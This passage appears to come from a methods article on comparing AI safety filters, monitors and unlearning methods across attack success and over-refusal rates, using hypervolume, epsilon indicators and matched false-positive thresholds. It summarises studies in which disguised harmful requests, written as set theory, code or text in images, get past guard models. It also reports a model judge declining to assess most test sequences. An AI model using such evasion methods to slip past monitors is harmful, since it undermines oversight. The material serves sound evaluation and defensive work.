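In particular, B's setting at 10% over-refusal now adds nothing to B's hypervolume, because the setting's rectangle would begin where the measuring stops. Yet a company with a budget of 10% would choose that setting, and would get 12% attack success where C offers 25%. A hypervolume that stops at the budget therefore differs from a matched comparison at the budget, because it averages over all the smaller budgets, including many that the company has no reason to adopt.

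In *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018) call the reference point arbitrary and the freedom to choose it "often unwanted". They add that the size of a dominated region alone does not show how close a set comes to the best possible front.

Most rules for limiting this freedom start from the *nadir*, the point that combines the worst value of each metric on a front. According to Tang, Liang and Li (2026), in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, a common choice is a point slightly worse than the nadir, such as 1.1 times its values. If the true front is unknown, testers pool all the methods' results and use the front of the pool. For the three filters, the pooled front consists of C's settings at 1% and 3% and B's at 5%, 10%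 and 20%. Its nadir is (20, 35), so the reference point is (22, 38.5). The rule needs some care, because adding the undefended and refuse-everything models to the pool would move the reference point to (110, 77), and no system can refuse 110% of harmless requests.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a study of training language models to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, takes the worst value that any method obtained on each metric and goes a tenth of the range beyond it. For the filters that gives (21.9, 65.3). *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) does much the same on most of its benchmarks, with an offset of only 1%. (Such rules make each method's score depend on which other methods are in the table.)

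The pooled-nadir rule and the tenth-of-the-range rule both rank the filters in the order B, A, C. But B's hypervolume is 74% larger than C's under the pooled-nadir rule (421.5 to 242.5) and 19% larger under the tenth-of-the-range rule (955 to 801). A claim that a method "improves hypervolume by 19%" is therefore close to meaningless without the reference point.

A reference point can also be chosen independently of the results. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) uses the worst possible value, zero accuracy, on all but one of its datasets. This makes scores comparable across papers, but it can add a lot of irrelevant area to the total. With a reference point of (100, 100), filter B scores 8,944, of which 7,440 comes from over-refusal rates above 20%, where hardly anyone would run a filter.

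*APEX* (2026), which tunes an image generator towards several goals at once, uses the untuned model's scores as the reference point for its main results, so the hypervolume measures the gain over that model. The same choice would fail for most safety methods. An undefended model that never refuses a harmless request already has the best possible over-refusal rate, so no filter can improve on it and every filter would have a hypervolume of zero.

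A method can also score zero because the reference point is too close to the front. Tang and colleagues compared evolutionary algorithms on problems with up to 5,000 variables and found the gaps between them so large that only the best algorithm would have scored above zero with a reference point near the front. They instead based their reference point on the results of random sampling, which were poor enough for every algorithm to beat.

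A sensible reference point for a safety comparison combines the over-refusal budget of the intended deployment with the undefended model's attack success rate, both fixed before the tests begin. Even this choice can decide which method wins, as it does for B and C, so the hypervolume is worth computing for two or three budgets.

Testers who care about only part of a curve can take the area under the attack success curve between two over-refusal rates and divide it by the width of that range, which gives the average attack success rate there. Between 1% and 5% over-refusal, the averages are 32.5% for C, 41.5% for B and 51% for A. Between 5% and 20%, they are 15.3% for B, 22% for A and 26% for C. C has the lowest average in the first range and the highest in the second because the curves cross, which can't be seen from a single total.

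These averages treat the curve as a series of steps. Joining the points with straight lines instead changes the averages over the range from 1% to 5% to 30.8% for C and 34.5% for B, which shrinks C's lead from nine percentage points to less than four. Anyone who reports such an area should say whether it was calculated with steps or straight lines.

*Joint Entropy Search for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Tu, Gandy and colleagues, 2022) uses a weighted hypervolume that can concentrate on one region of a front. On a standard test problem, this measure showed what ordinary hypervolume would not have revealed, that all the search algorithms compared quickly found the right-hand part of the front and had most of their difficulty on the left.

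### Rescaling an axis

Dominance depends only on which of two values is lower. If g is any strictly increasing function, such as a logarithm or square root, then r₁ ≤ r₂ exactly when g(r₁) ≤ g(r₂). Replacing every over-refusal rate r with g(r) therefore leaves all the dominance relations between sets unchanged.

Hypervolume multiplies distances, so it is less robust to rescaling. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a linear rescaling, which replaces r with c·r + d for some positive c, leaves the ranking unchanged as long as the reference point is rescaled too. Every width in the staircase is multiplied by c, and so is every hypervolume. For example, writing over-refusal as a fraction instead of a percentage divides every hypervolume by 100.

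A curved rescaling stretches some parts of the axis more than others. On a base-10 logarithmic axis, the distance from 1% to 3% over-refusal is log 3 − log 1 = 0.48, and the distance from 20% to 25% is only 0.10. The range from 1% to 3%, where filter C has its biggest lead, takes up 8% of the distance from 1% to 25% on the ordinary axis and 34% on the logarithmic one. With the reference point still at 25% over-refusal and 60% attack success, C now scores 42.3, B 41.8 and A 30.5. C is now ahead of B, although the results at every setting are unchanged. This kind of rescaling can never put A ahead of B, because B dominates A.

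Tu, Gandy and colleagues give a similar example, in which an increasing transformation of the axes reverses the hypervolume ranking of two fronts. They explain that hypervolume treats a linear change in one metric as equivalent to a linear change in another, which may not match the priorities of the person choosing a method. A linear axis for over-refusal is appropriate if each wrongly refused request does the same harm. A logarithmic axis gives a rise from 1% to 2% the same weight as a rise from 10% to 20%, which is harder to defend by counting refused requests. Logarithmic axes are still a natural way to plot rates that range from 0.05% to 20%, and a hypervolume computed from such a plot uses the same weighting.

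The same issue affects programs that search for good settings automatically. Vermetten and Rook (2026), in *Exploration of Pareto-preserving Search Space Transformations in Multi-objective Test Functions*, observe that many algorithms for improving a single metric behave identically after an increasing transformation of that metric, since they only check which value is better. This no longer holds with several metrics.

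### What a larger hypervolume proves

If S is better than T, in the sense defined by Zitzler and colleagues, and all the points lie inside the reference point, then S is guaranteed to have the larger hypervolume, because it dominates everything that T dominates and some extra area. Many other scores lack this guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, because a larger hypervolume for S only rules out that T is better than S. Either S is better or the two are incomparable. B can therefore beat C by 1009 to 805 with one reference point and lose by 264 to 270 with another. The first result rules out that C is better than B, and the second rules out that B is better than C, so the two filters are incomparable.

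Hypervolume is a score that describes one set on its own. Zitzler and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that no finite list of such scores, combined by any rule, can determine exactly when one set is better than another if there are two or more metrics that can take any real value. Adding a score for closeness to the ideal corner and another for how evenly the points spread along the curve therefore cannot make the comparison exact.

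The proof is a counting argument. Moving along a downward-sloping line on the plot, such as the points where over-refusal and attack success add up to 50%, improves one metric and worsens the other. Any two points on the line are therefore incomparable, and every collection of points from it is a possible trade-off curve. There are infinitely many such collections and infinitely many finite lists of real numbers, but the collections form a larger infinity. So two different collections, S and T, must have identical scores on the whole list.

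Some point p belongs to one of these sets, say S, but not to the other, T. We can assume S has at least one other point, because leaving out single-point sets doesn't change the count. Then S is better than the set containing only p, since it has p and another point. T is not better than that set, because every point of T is incomparable with p. But S and T have the same scores, so any rule based on the scores must give the same result when comparing each with that set, and it will be wrong about one of them.

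The theorem depends on allowing sets of any size. If no set has more than five points, for example, a single number is enough to determine whether one set dominates another, and Zitzler and colleagues construct one by interleaving the digits of all the coordinates. Their number is just the raw data in compressed form, and it doesn't measure how much better one set is. They also show that if every score on the list has to respect dominance by itself, the list needs at least as many scores as there are metrics, even for comparing single points. In practice, a table of summary scores cannot replace the operating points, and reporting all the points from a sweep of five settings on two metrics takes only ten numbers.

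Hypervolume is also one of the safer choices. *Performance indicators in multiobjective optimization* (2021) reviews 63 measures of a front's quality. Zitzler and colleagues examined 22 single-set scores and found that 13 of them support no conclusion about which set is better. One of these is generational distance, the average distance from a set's points to the best possible front. Suppose lower values are better on both metrics and the best possible front consists of the points (1, 0) and (0, 10). The point (2, 5) beats (3, 9) on both metrics, but it lies 5.1 units from the front while (3, 9) lies only 3.2 units away, so generational distance ranks the worse point higher.

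### Comparing two sets directly

Theorem 1 leaves room for scores that look at two sets together. The *additive epsilon indicator*, which Zitzler and colleagues define alongside a version based on ratios, is the smallest amount that someone would have to subtract from every metric of S for S to weakly dominate T:

ε(S, T) = max over t in T, min over s in S, max over metrics i, of (sᵢ − tᵢ).

To compute the indicator by hand, we measure how far each point of S falls short of a point t of T on the metric where it falls furthest short. We keep the smallest of these shortfalls for each t, and the indicator is the largest one kept. For filter B against filter C, one of the hardest points to match is C's setting with 1% over-refusal and 35% attack success. B's nearest setting has 3% over-refusal and 33% attack success, so it falls short by two percentage points on over-refusal. For C against B,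 the hardest point is B's setting with 20% over-refusal and 7% attack success. The closest C comes is 23% attack success at the same over-refusal rate, a shortfall of 16 percentage points.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Filter B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Filter C | 13 | 16 | 0 |

Comparing two sets requires both ε(S, T) and ε(T, S). If ε(S, T) is zero or less and ε(T, S) is above zero, S is better than T, as with B and A (0 and 6). If both are above zero, the sets are incomparable, as with B and C (2 and 16). If both are zero, the sets are identical. If ε(S, T) is negative, S strictly dominates T.

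The size of the indicator is also informative when sets are incomparable. Filter B never falls more than two percentage points short of C, while C falls as much as 16 short of B, so a buyer who doesn't yet know the budget would risk less by choosing B. Including the extra setting of filter A at 19% over-refusal raises the indicator for B against A from 0 to 1. B then no longer counts as better, but the small value means it comes close.

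The epsilon indicator and hypervolume can favour different methods on the same data. If the sweep had stopped at 5% over-refusal, the epsilon values would be 2 for B against C and 6 for C against B, which favours B. Hypervolume, computed from the same three settings of each filter with a reference point of (10, 60), favours C. Hypervolume averages over a range of budgets, whereas epsilon depends only on the worst shortfall. Neither ranking can be called the correct one when the sets are incomparable.

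Epsilon also depends on units, because one percentage point of over-refusal counts the same as one of attack success. The ratio version avoids this by measuring the factor by which one set is worse. It gives 1.43 for B against C and 3.29 for C against B, but it requires every value to be above zero, so it cannot handle a method with no over-refusal or no successful attacks.

Other two-set measures are easier to explain. The coverage indicator is the share of one set's points that the other set equals or dominates. B covers three of C's five settings and C covers two of B's, though a tester could change these shares by adding thresholds on one side of the crossing. Hypervolume also has a two-set form, which is the area that one set dominates and the other doesn't. With the reference point at (25, 60), B alone dominates an area of 240 and C alone an area of 36. Reporting both areas shows that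 the curves cross, while reporting only the difference between the two totals, 204, does not. The drawback of all such measures is that they produce many values to report. Pairwise comparison of the 21 models tested by Al Hasan and Biswas would take 420 values.

### Rankings over a range of weights

A tester can also rank methods by a weighted sum of their metrics. A single weight is hard to justify, so *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) uses a range of weights. This benchmark tests safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward without breaking safety constraints. Its nine tasks simulate industrial problems, such as running a power grid or managing a supply chain.

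For each task, they first keep only the algorithms on the Pareto front of reward and constraint violations. They then rescale both metrics to run from 0 to 1 and compute

S(α) = α · reward − (1 − α) · violations

for 101 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. The algorithm with the highest score at the largest number of these values is the best performer for that task. One algorithm, TRPOLag, was on the front in seven tasks and the best performer in three, more than any other on both counts.

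The procedure also works on Qwen, Falcon and DeepSeek, the three models on the Pareto front in Al Hasan and Biswas's results. Lower is better on both metrics, so the model with the lowest weighted sum wins. Each metric is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the three models, and α is the weight on over-refusal. Falcon wins at α = 0, where over-refusal doesn't matter. Qwen wins at the 94 values from 0.01 to 0.94, and DeepSeek wins at the remaining six. The weights therefore separate Qwen from the other two, which dominance could not do.

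The share of weights is presented as a measurement but still depends on a judgement, because it treats every value of α as equally plausible. What a given α means depends on the rescaling. Ramanujam and colleagues warn that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour algorithms with high reward. If one algorithm commits 10,000 violations, two others with 10 and 100 will look almost the same on a scale from 0 to 1. The share also counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. The R2 utilities studied by Tu, Kantas and colleagues take the margins into account, because they average the best weighted score over all the weights. Hypervolume is an R2 utility with a different formula in place of the weighted sum.

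Weighted sums also miss some points whatever the weights, as happened with filter C's 20% setting. All the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum means sliding that line as far towards the ideal corner as it can go while still touching a point. If the front has a dent, where it bends away from the ideal corner, the line never stops at the points inside the dent, whatever its slope. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a paper on treatment effects, gives the same explanation.

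The pooled front of filters B and C has such a dent. Its first three points are C at 1% over-refusal and 35% attack success, C at 3% and 30%, and B at 5% and 22%. If each percentage point of over-refusal counts λ times as much as one of attack success, the three weighted sums are λ + 35, 3λ + 30 and 5λ + 22. The second is lower than the first only if λ is below 2.5, and lower than the third only if λ is above 4. No λ satisfies both conditions, so minimizing a weighted sum never selects C's 3% setting, even though it is the best setting available to anyone who can accept at most 3% over-refusal.

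The *Chebyshev* formula, which scores each point by its worst weighted metric instead of the sum, can reach into dents. Suppose over-refusal counts ten times as much as attack success, and each point's score is the larger of 10·r and a. The three points now score 35, 30 and 50, so the 3% setting wins. The lines of equal score have a square corner, which fits into a dent where a straight line cannot. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, confirms that the Chebyshev formula can reach the whole front as the weights vary, while a weighted sum finds only the parts without dents. The Chebyshev formula makes training harder because it isn't smooth where the worst metric changes, and the methods that train neural networks work best on smooth functions.

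A method that can reach the whole front in theory may still miss part of it in practice. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) trained reinforcement learning programs with 11 weightings on a problem whose front has dents. The weighted sum missed the solutions in the dents, and the Chebyshev formula found several solutions but missed part of the front. A method that tracks whole sets of trade-offs while it learns found most of the solutions in less than half the training time.

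Some fronts have no dent. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used the Chebyshev formula to improve the software that surrounds an AI agent. On one benchmark, the front held only two versions in the early rounds, and by the last round a single version was best on both objectives. The formula still helped guide the search by rejecting changes that improved one objective by making the other worse.

For safety methods, dents matter most when the dial is a weight in a training loss, as in the unlearning methods that balance forgetting against retaining. That loss is a weighted sum, so if training minimises it, a sweep of the weight will skip any dent, however many values are tried. A tester who needs a point inside the dent can cap one metric, such as over-refusal at 3%, and train for the best value of the other under that cap.

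## Comparing filters and monitors at an equal guardrail value

When two trade-off curves cross, no summary number can establish which method is better. A company that already knows what guardrail value it will accept only needs to compare the methods at that value. This matched comparison is easiest with filters and with monitors, which watch a model's inputs, internal activations or actions and raise an alarm. Both usually produce a score, so a tester can set the threshold almost anywhere.

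### Setting the thresholds

The tester first declares a guardrail level, such as blocking 1% of harmless prompts. For each filter, they then find the threshold that gives this rate on a calibration set, which is a set of harmless prompts not used in the final test. The tester freezes the thresholds, runs every filter on the test prompts and compares the attack success rates. Each filter needs its own threshold because one may score a tenth of harmless prompts above 0.5 and another almost none.

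The test also needs harmless prompts. The over-refusal rate on those prompts will differ slightly from the declared rate, and readers need the actual rates to see how close the match is.

A tester who sets the threshold on the test prompts will hit the declared level exactly, but only because the threshold was fitted to those prompts. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) compare Gate, their own detector of malicious prompts, with rivals' published results. On each benchmark, they re-tuned Gate to the rival's published false-positive rate, which for a filter is the same as its over-refusal rate. They chose the threshold and scored the result on the same benchmark rows, and they acknowledge that this slightly overstates Gate's performance.

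The choice of harmless prompts matters at least as much. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets every monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, which Cunningham and colleagues also used for matching. The same thresholds flag between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. A company whose users resemble those in LMSYS-Chat-1M would get two to four times the false alarms it had planned for, and the monitors would no longer have equal false-alarm rates. The paper's main finding held when the thresholds were reset on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Every monitor still caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered.

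For some uses, ordinary chat is the wrong calibration set. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tests filters on instructions to robots. Its main thresholds come from chat prompts, so the paper also resets them on 71 harmless robot instructions, first allowing one false alarm (1.4%) and then gradually allowing more. With seven false alarms (9.9%), between 13% and 62% of the runs in its harder set, depending on the filter, still ended with the robot completing a harmful task that the filter had missed. These filters could catch implied harm only by blocking many more harmless instructions. Methods matched at one false-positive rate can also stop matching after the underlying model is updated, so *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports the actual false-positive rate after an update divided by its target.

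### Caps and exact equality

Many comparisons cap the guardrail metric instead of fixing it. For each method, the tester solves

minimise a(θ) subject to r(θ) ≤ b,

where θ is the threshold, a is attack success, r is over-refusal and b is the budget. Exact matching replaces the inequality with r(θ) = b. For a filter with finely spaced scores, the two give the same answer, because lowering the threshold can only stop more attacks and the best setting uses up the whole budget.

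Comparing methods under a cap and comparing them at an equal guardrail value can give different results when a method stays below the cap. Suppose a fourth invented filter, D, has only one setting, with 1% over-refusal and 36% attack success. Under a 5% cap on over-refusal, filter B wins because at 5% its attack success falls to 22%. At exactly 1% over-refusal, D wins because B's attack success is 50%. A buyer who can tolerate 5% over-refusal should choose B, while a researcher who wants to know which filter better separates harmful from harmless prompts at D's strictness should conclude that D does.

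When the false-positive rate moves in steps, the threshold nearest the target can give a different result from one that must stay at or below it. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested a classifier that flags protein sequences resembling toxins. It used 362 harmless sequences, so each false positive added 0.276 percentage points and no threshold gave exactly 1%. The nearest setting allowed four false positives (1.105%) and caught 72.0% of the toxin stand-ins. A strict 1% cap would allow only three (0.829%), and the classifier then caught 71.0%. The difference is small here, but testers should apply the same rule to every method, since choosing the nearest setting can leave some methods above the target and others below it.

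The metric the tester optimises under the cap also matters. Goehausen and Sousa choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, among those with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. At that threshold, Gate catches 95.4% of attacks. Without the cap, the threshold with the highest F1 catches 98.9% but has a false-positive rate of 4.2%, which means four times as many false alarms.

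A cap limits only the metric it is set on. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a way to set thresholds that guarantees a limit on how often legitimate events trigger each kind of response, provided that future events resemble the calibration data. It doesn't guarantee what share of attacks will be caught, so the comparison still has to measure that share.

### When the match is only approximate

Some monitors have no threshold that a tester can adjust in small steps. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reads each action an AI agent proposes and outputs an instruction to continue, ask for clarification or stop. Attack success is the share of unsafe task recordings in which the monitor fails to step in in time to prevent the harm. Utility is the share of safe recordings in which the monitor never raises an alarm, so over-refusal is 100% minus utility.

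To move StepSafe along its trade-off, Gu and colleagues trained a second, "utility-leaning" version, raising the reward from 1 to 1.25 for correctly letting an action proceed. They compared both versions with StepGuard, the strongest earlier open monitor by a score that combines the two metrics.

| Monitor | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, default | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe, utility-leaning | 32.4% | 84.3% |
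| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |

StepSafe's default version has slightly more utility than StepGuard and an attack success rate 5.1 points lower. Its utility-leaning version has a slightly lower attack success rate than StepGuard and 5.8 points more utility. Each version is therefore better than StepGuard on both measures. StepSafe also raised fewer false alarms, so extra false alarms don't explain its lower attack success rate. Reducing the default version's utility to exactly match StepGuard's 78.5% would probably lower its attack success rate further.

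A mismatch in the other direction would need a correction. Suppose StepSafe's default version had reached only 77.0% utility, 1.5 points below StepGuard. Between its two versions, StepSafe trades 4.8 points of attack success for 4.3 points of utility, or about 1.1 points of attack success per point of utility. At that rate, the extra strictness would account for about 1.7 points of its 5.1-point lead, leaving about 3.4. This estimate assumes that the rate stays the same nearby, so it is only suitable for small mismatches.

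Differences between training runs are small compared with the main gaps. Over three runs of the default version, attack success averaged 28.0% with a standard deviation of 0.6, and utility averaged 79.7% with a standard deviation of 0.8. The utility-leaning version's 0.3-point lead in attack success is within this variation and is best treated as a tie, but its 5.8-point lead in utility is much larger.

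The result covers only operating points near StepGuard's. Another monitor, AgentDoG, had 8.2% attack success and 41.3% utility. Gu and colleagues did not train a version of StepSafe that strict, so their results don't show whether StepSafe or AgentDoG would be better at that level.

### Several budgets instead of one

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much a conclusion can depend on the budget. They tested guards (classifiers that screen requests before they reach a model) on two models that accept images and text. They disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, including as set theory, computer code and text inside a picture. A request counted as broken if any of the eleven disguises worked. The harmless prompts came from the hard part of OR-Bench, whose prompts are designed to sound alarming.

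Each of five guards ran in three arrangements: alone, behind a preprocessor that transcribes images and restates the request in plain language, and behind the same preprocessor with an added step that also screens the text before it is restated. With two models, this made 30 configurations. Without a guard, the first model, Qwen2.5-VL, had an attack success rate of 89% and refused 25.8% of the harmless prompts.

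Zhang and colleagues tested each guard alone at a range of thresholds to check whether badly chosen thresholds explained the poor results. They reused the unguarded model's answers, which they had already judged, and computed only the guards' scores.

Under a 35% over-refusal budget, four of the five guards had no usable setting. Their only threshold within the budget blocks nothing, which leaves attack success at 89%. The fifth, LlamaGuard-3, could lower attack success to 57%. A budget of about 50% would have let two of the others lower it too, ThinkGuard to 65% and Qwen3Guard to 68%. Even with a 60% budget, no guard got attack success below 56%.

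These are the lowest attack success rates for Qwen2.5-VL within each budget, among the 30 configurations with their guards at the standard thresholds.

| Over-refusal budget | Lowest attack success rate | Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or 35% | 66% | LlamaGuard-3 alone |
| 40% to 80% | 49% | LlamaGuard-3 with preprocessing and extra screening |
| 85% | 43% | WildGuard with preprocessing and extra screening |

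Tightening the budget from 40% to 35% raises attack success by 17 points, while loosening it from 40% to 80% does not lower it at all. The full LlamaGuard-3 arrangement has an over-refusal rate of 35.5%, so it would look like a clear success in a paper that declared only a 40% budget but would miss the cutoff by half a point, and be left out entirely, in a paper that declared only 35%.

The position of the jump is sensitive to the choice of harmless prompts. With an earlier set, which covered only two of OR-Bench's ten categories, the same arrangement had 33% over-refusal and the jump came between budgets of 35% and 30%. The size of the jump also depends on which settings the tester allows. LlamaGuard-3 alone can reach 57% within a 35% budget after its threshold is moved, so the loss from tightening the budget may be nearer 8 points than 17. Declaring budgets of 30%, 35%, 40% and 50% would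 reveal both problems, which a single budget would hide.

The budgets also need to suit the model behind the guard. The second model, InternVL3, refuses 59.8% of these harmless prompts with no guard at all, so a guard that only adds refusals can't meet a 35% or 50% budget. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the increase over each model's own rate. The full LlamaGuard-3 arrangement adds 9.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL and 4.0 on InternVL3. Capping the increase is a fairer way to compare guards across models, but the total is the refusal rate that a company's users will experience.

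In the same study, rewording the preprocessor's instructions cut attack success from 45% to 28% on nine of the attacks, but over-refusal rose from 63.5% to 78.5%. Because the two versions were not compared at the same over-refusal rate, we can't tell whether the new wording is better or just stricter. Adding SemanticSmooth, a defence that paraphrases a request several times and returns the majority response, lowered attack success for the full WildGuard arrangement from 43% to 30% across all eleven attacks. Over-refusal stayed at about 84%, so the comparison was matched without adjusting a threshold. This looks like a real improvement, but its size is uncertain because the comparison covers only one guard and one model, and attack success in repeated runs without SemanticSmooth ranged from 35% to 56%.

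### Comparing a tunable method with a fixed one

Some methods offer only one operating point. A language model used as a judge may output only "allow" or "refuse", and the vendor of a commercial filter may not disclose its scores. The tester can still compare such a method with a tunable one by setting the tunable method to the fixed method's false-positive rate.

Mahaboob Ali and colleagues made this comparison between their protein classifier and three Claude models acting as judges. They used a benchmark version of the classifier, not the one in their released software. All four screened the same 482 toxin stand-ins and 362 harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 8.0% of the harmless sequences and 83.0% of the toxin stand-ins. At the same 8.0% false-positive rate, the classifier caught 98.8% of the toxin stand-ins.

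These figures count a refusal to judge a sequence as an alarm. This rule has a large effect because Opus declined to judge 76% of the toxin stand-ins. Without the declined sequences, Opus has a false-positive rate of 1.5% and catches 28.1% of the remaining toxin stand-ins. A fixed method therefore has a definite operating point only after the tester has decided how to treat missing answers. Counting refusals as alarms suits a system that blocks whatever its judge won't assess. Leaving them out measures performance only on the sequences Opus judged, which are an unrepresentative subset because it declined harmful sequences far more often than harmless ones.

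A high false-positive rate makes the comparison less informative. Under the first rule, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 83.2% of the toxin stand-ins. The classifier catches nearly everything at that false-positive rate, but so would many weaker classifiers.

A comparison at a false-positive rate of zero may not be meaningful, because any filter can reach that rate by blocking nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed all 482 toxin stand-ins. It rejected one harmless sequence, but only because it wrongly flagged valid letters as errors, so its false-positive rate for hazard judgements was zero. Haiku's operating point is the same as having no filter. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues treat the classifier's result at the same false-positive rate as undefined.

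If a fixed method catches some attacks without any false positives, the tester can set the tunable method's threshold just above its highest score on a harmless item and compare how many attacks each method catches. In a smaller test with 100 harmless sequences, the protein classifier caught 63.0% of the toxin stand-ins with either zero or one false positive allowed. But zero false positives out of 100 is consistent with a true rate as high as 2.95% (the 95% upper bound), so the tester should also repeat the comparison at false-positive rates of 1% and 3%.

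The fixed method can also be the model's own refusals. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, studied monitors that read the internal activations of 15 language models. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. Monitors that read the activations at the end of the user's request were more independent of the model's decision to refuse, but caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did.

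Part of the 12-point gain came from how refusals were counted. The count relied on searching each reply for stock phrases, so it missed refusals worded differently. At an equal false-positive rate, a monitor can beat the model's refusals only by catching harmful prompts that the model appears to have answered. If the model refused a harmful prompt but the search missed the refusal, flagging that prompt makes the monitor's advantage look larger than it is.

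Both studies matched the methods on the test items because they had measured the fixed method's false-positive rate on those items. A tester with enough harmless items could split them in half, use one half to measure the fixed method's rate and set the threshold, and test on the other half.

### Which metric to hold equal, and who chooses the level

For filters, holding over-refusal equal is usually more practical than holding attack success equal. Harmless prompts are plentiful, and the people who write them aren't trying to defeat the filter. Attack success depends on the attacks in the test, so filters matched on one set of attacks may no longer match when a new attack is added. Holding over-refusal equal also lets the tester set thresholds without any harmful prompts.

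Holding safety equal makes more sense when the safety requirement is set in advance. If a regulator or company policy allows no more than 5% of attacks to succeed, the useful comparison is how many harmless requests each method refuses at that limit. Gu and colleagues matched the methods both ways, which a tester should do whenever there is no clear reason to prefer one.

Matching filters on their over-refusal rate may also hide differences in who gets refused. Two filters can each block 1% of harmless prompts while one spreads its mistakes evenly across users and the other blocks most nurses' questions about overdoses. Testers can show the difference by also reporting the rate for each important group of users.

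Whoever will bear the consequences of false alarms should set the level. This is usually the company or agency that will run the system. At a million harmless requests a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 wrongful refusals and a 0.1% rate means 1,000. Goehausen and Sousa chose 1% because they consider it roughly the point at which users start to ignore or bypass a detector, and they describe it as a deployment choice. If a public benchmark has no single deployer, its maintainers can declare several levels before anyone submits results. Developers shouldn't pick a level after seeing which one favours their method.

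A competitor's published false-positive rate is a convenient point at which to compare filters, but often a poor one. On the ilion-bench benchmark, Goehausen and Sousa matched Gate to the 29.5% false-positive rate of a competitor, Lakera Guard. At that rate, Gate's F1 was 83.9% and Lakera Guard's was 80.9%. At the threshold used for Gate's headline results, its F1 on the same benchmark was only 74.6%. The matched comparison was fair, but few companies would run a filter that blocks nearly three in ten harmless messages.

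Their comparisons with other rivals are also selective. The column for the best competitor includes a matched result only if the rival published a false-positive rate and re-tuning Gate to that rate improved its score. If the best-scoring rival fails either condition, they try the next best, and if every rival fails, they omit the matched result. Each match may be sound, but together the matches give too favourable a picture of Gate.

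### What happens to the rest of the curve

One objection to matched comparisons is that they discard most of a sweep. The invented filter C beats B at 3% over-refusal but loses to it at 5%, and a comparison at 3% alone would not show the reversal.

The objection is correct that a comparison at a single matched value shows only that C is better than B at 3% over-refusal, not that C is better in general. But for a company that can't accept more than 3%, the rest of the curve would not change the decision.

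Readers have different budgets, so the comparison should cover the range in which they might run the method. When the setting is a threshold, testing extra levels takes almost no work. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* varies the threshold for one internal measure of harm to give false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Publishing the scores would let readers choose any level in between. When each setting needs a new training run, as with StepSafe, a research team may be able to test only two or three matched levels. Those levels are best placed near the likely budgets and far enough apart to show whether the methods' ranking changes.

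## Matching methods that have no threshold

A tester can bring two filters to the same over-refusal rate by moving their thresholds. Unlearning and refusal training have no threshold to move, because they change the model's weights, and each finished model has one operating point. Each additional point takes another training run with different settings. Papers therefore tend to compare one finished model with another, and often each is better on a different metric.

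Two common unlearning methods show how this happens. *Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training backwards, so that the model's prediction error on the unwanted text rises instead of falling, and nothing in the method stops the rise. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) pushes in the same direction but multiplies each push by

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β),

where p is the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. The weight w starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely, so NPO more or less stops by itself.

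In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent and NPO on Llama-2-7B, an open language model. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns questions and answers about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Before unlearning, the model reproduced the answers it should keep with a score of 0.83 out of 1 and those it should forget with a score of 0.77. When 5% of the material had to be forgotten, gradient ascent reduced both scores to 0.00, while NPO reduced them to 0.50 and 0.09 respectively. Gradient ascent forgot more and NPO kept more, so the two are incomparable, even though a model that has forgotten everything is unusable.

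### Mixing the weights from before and after unlearning

Wang and colleagues' solution, *unlearning with control*, moves each finished model back towards the original until all of them keep about the same share of the original performance. It does this by averaging the two sets of weights:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θᵤ,

where θ₀ is the weights before unlearning, θᵤ is the weights after it, and the mixing factor α lies between 0 and 1. The result is one model with its own behaviour, unlike a coin toss that sends each request to one of two models. At α = 0 it is the original model and at α = 1 the unlearned one, so α acts as a dial for a method that came without one.

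For each method, the tester then solves

maximise α subject to R(θ(α)) > τ·R(θ₀),

where R is the score on material the model should keep and τ is the share of that score to preserve. The largest permitted α preserves as much of the unlearning as possible. Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B and 0.95 for a second model, Phi-1.5. After this calibration, they compare the methods only on the material the model should forget.

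Finding α requires no training. The search starts at α = 0.5, moves up if the mixed model meets the floor and down if it doesn't, and keeps halving the interval. This works only if the retained score falls steadily as α rises, which was roughly true of the four methods plotted, on both models.

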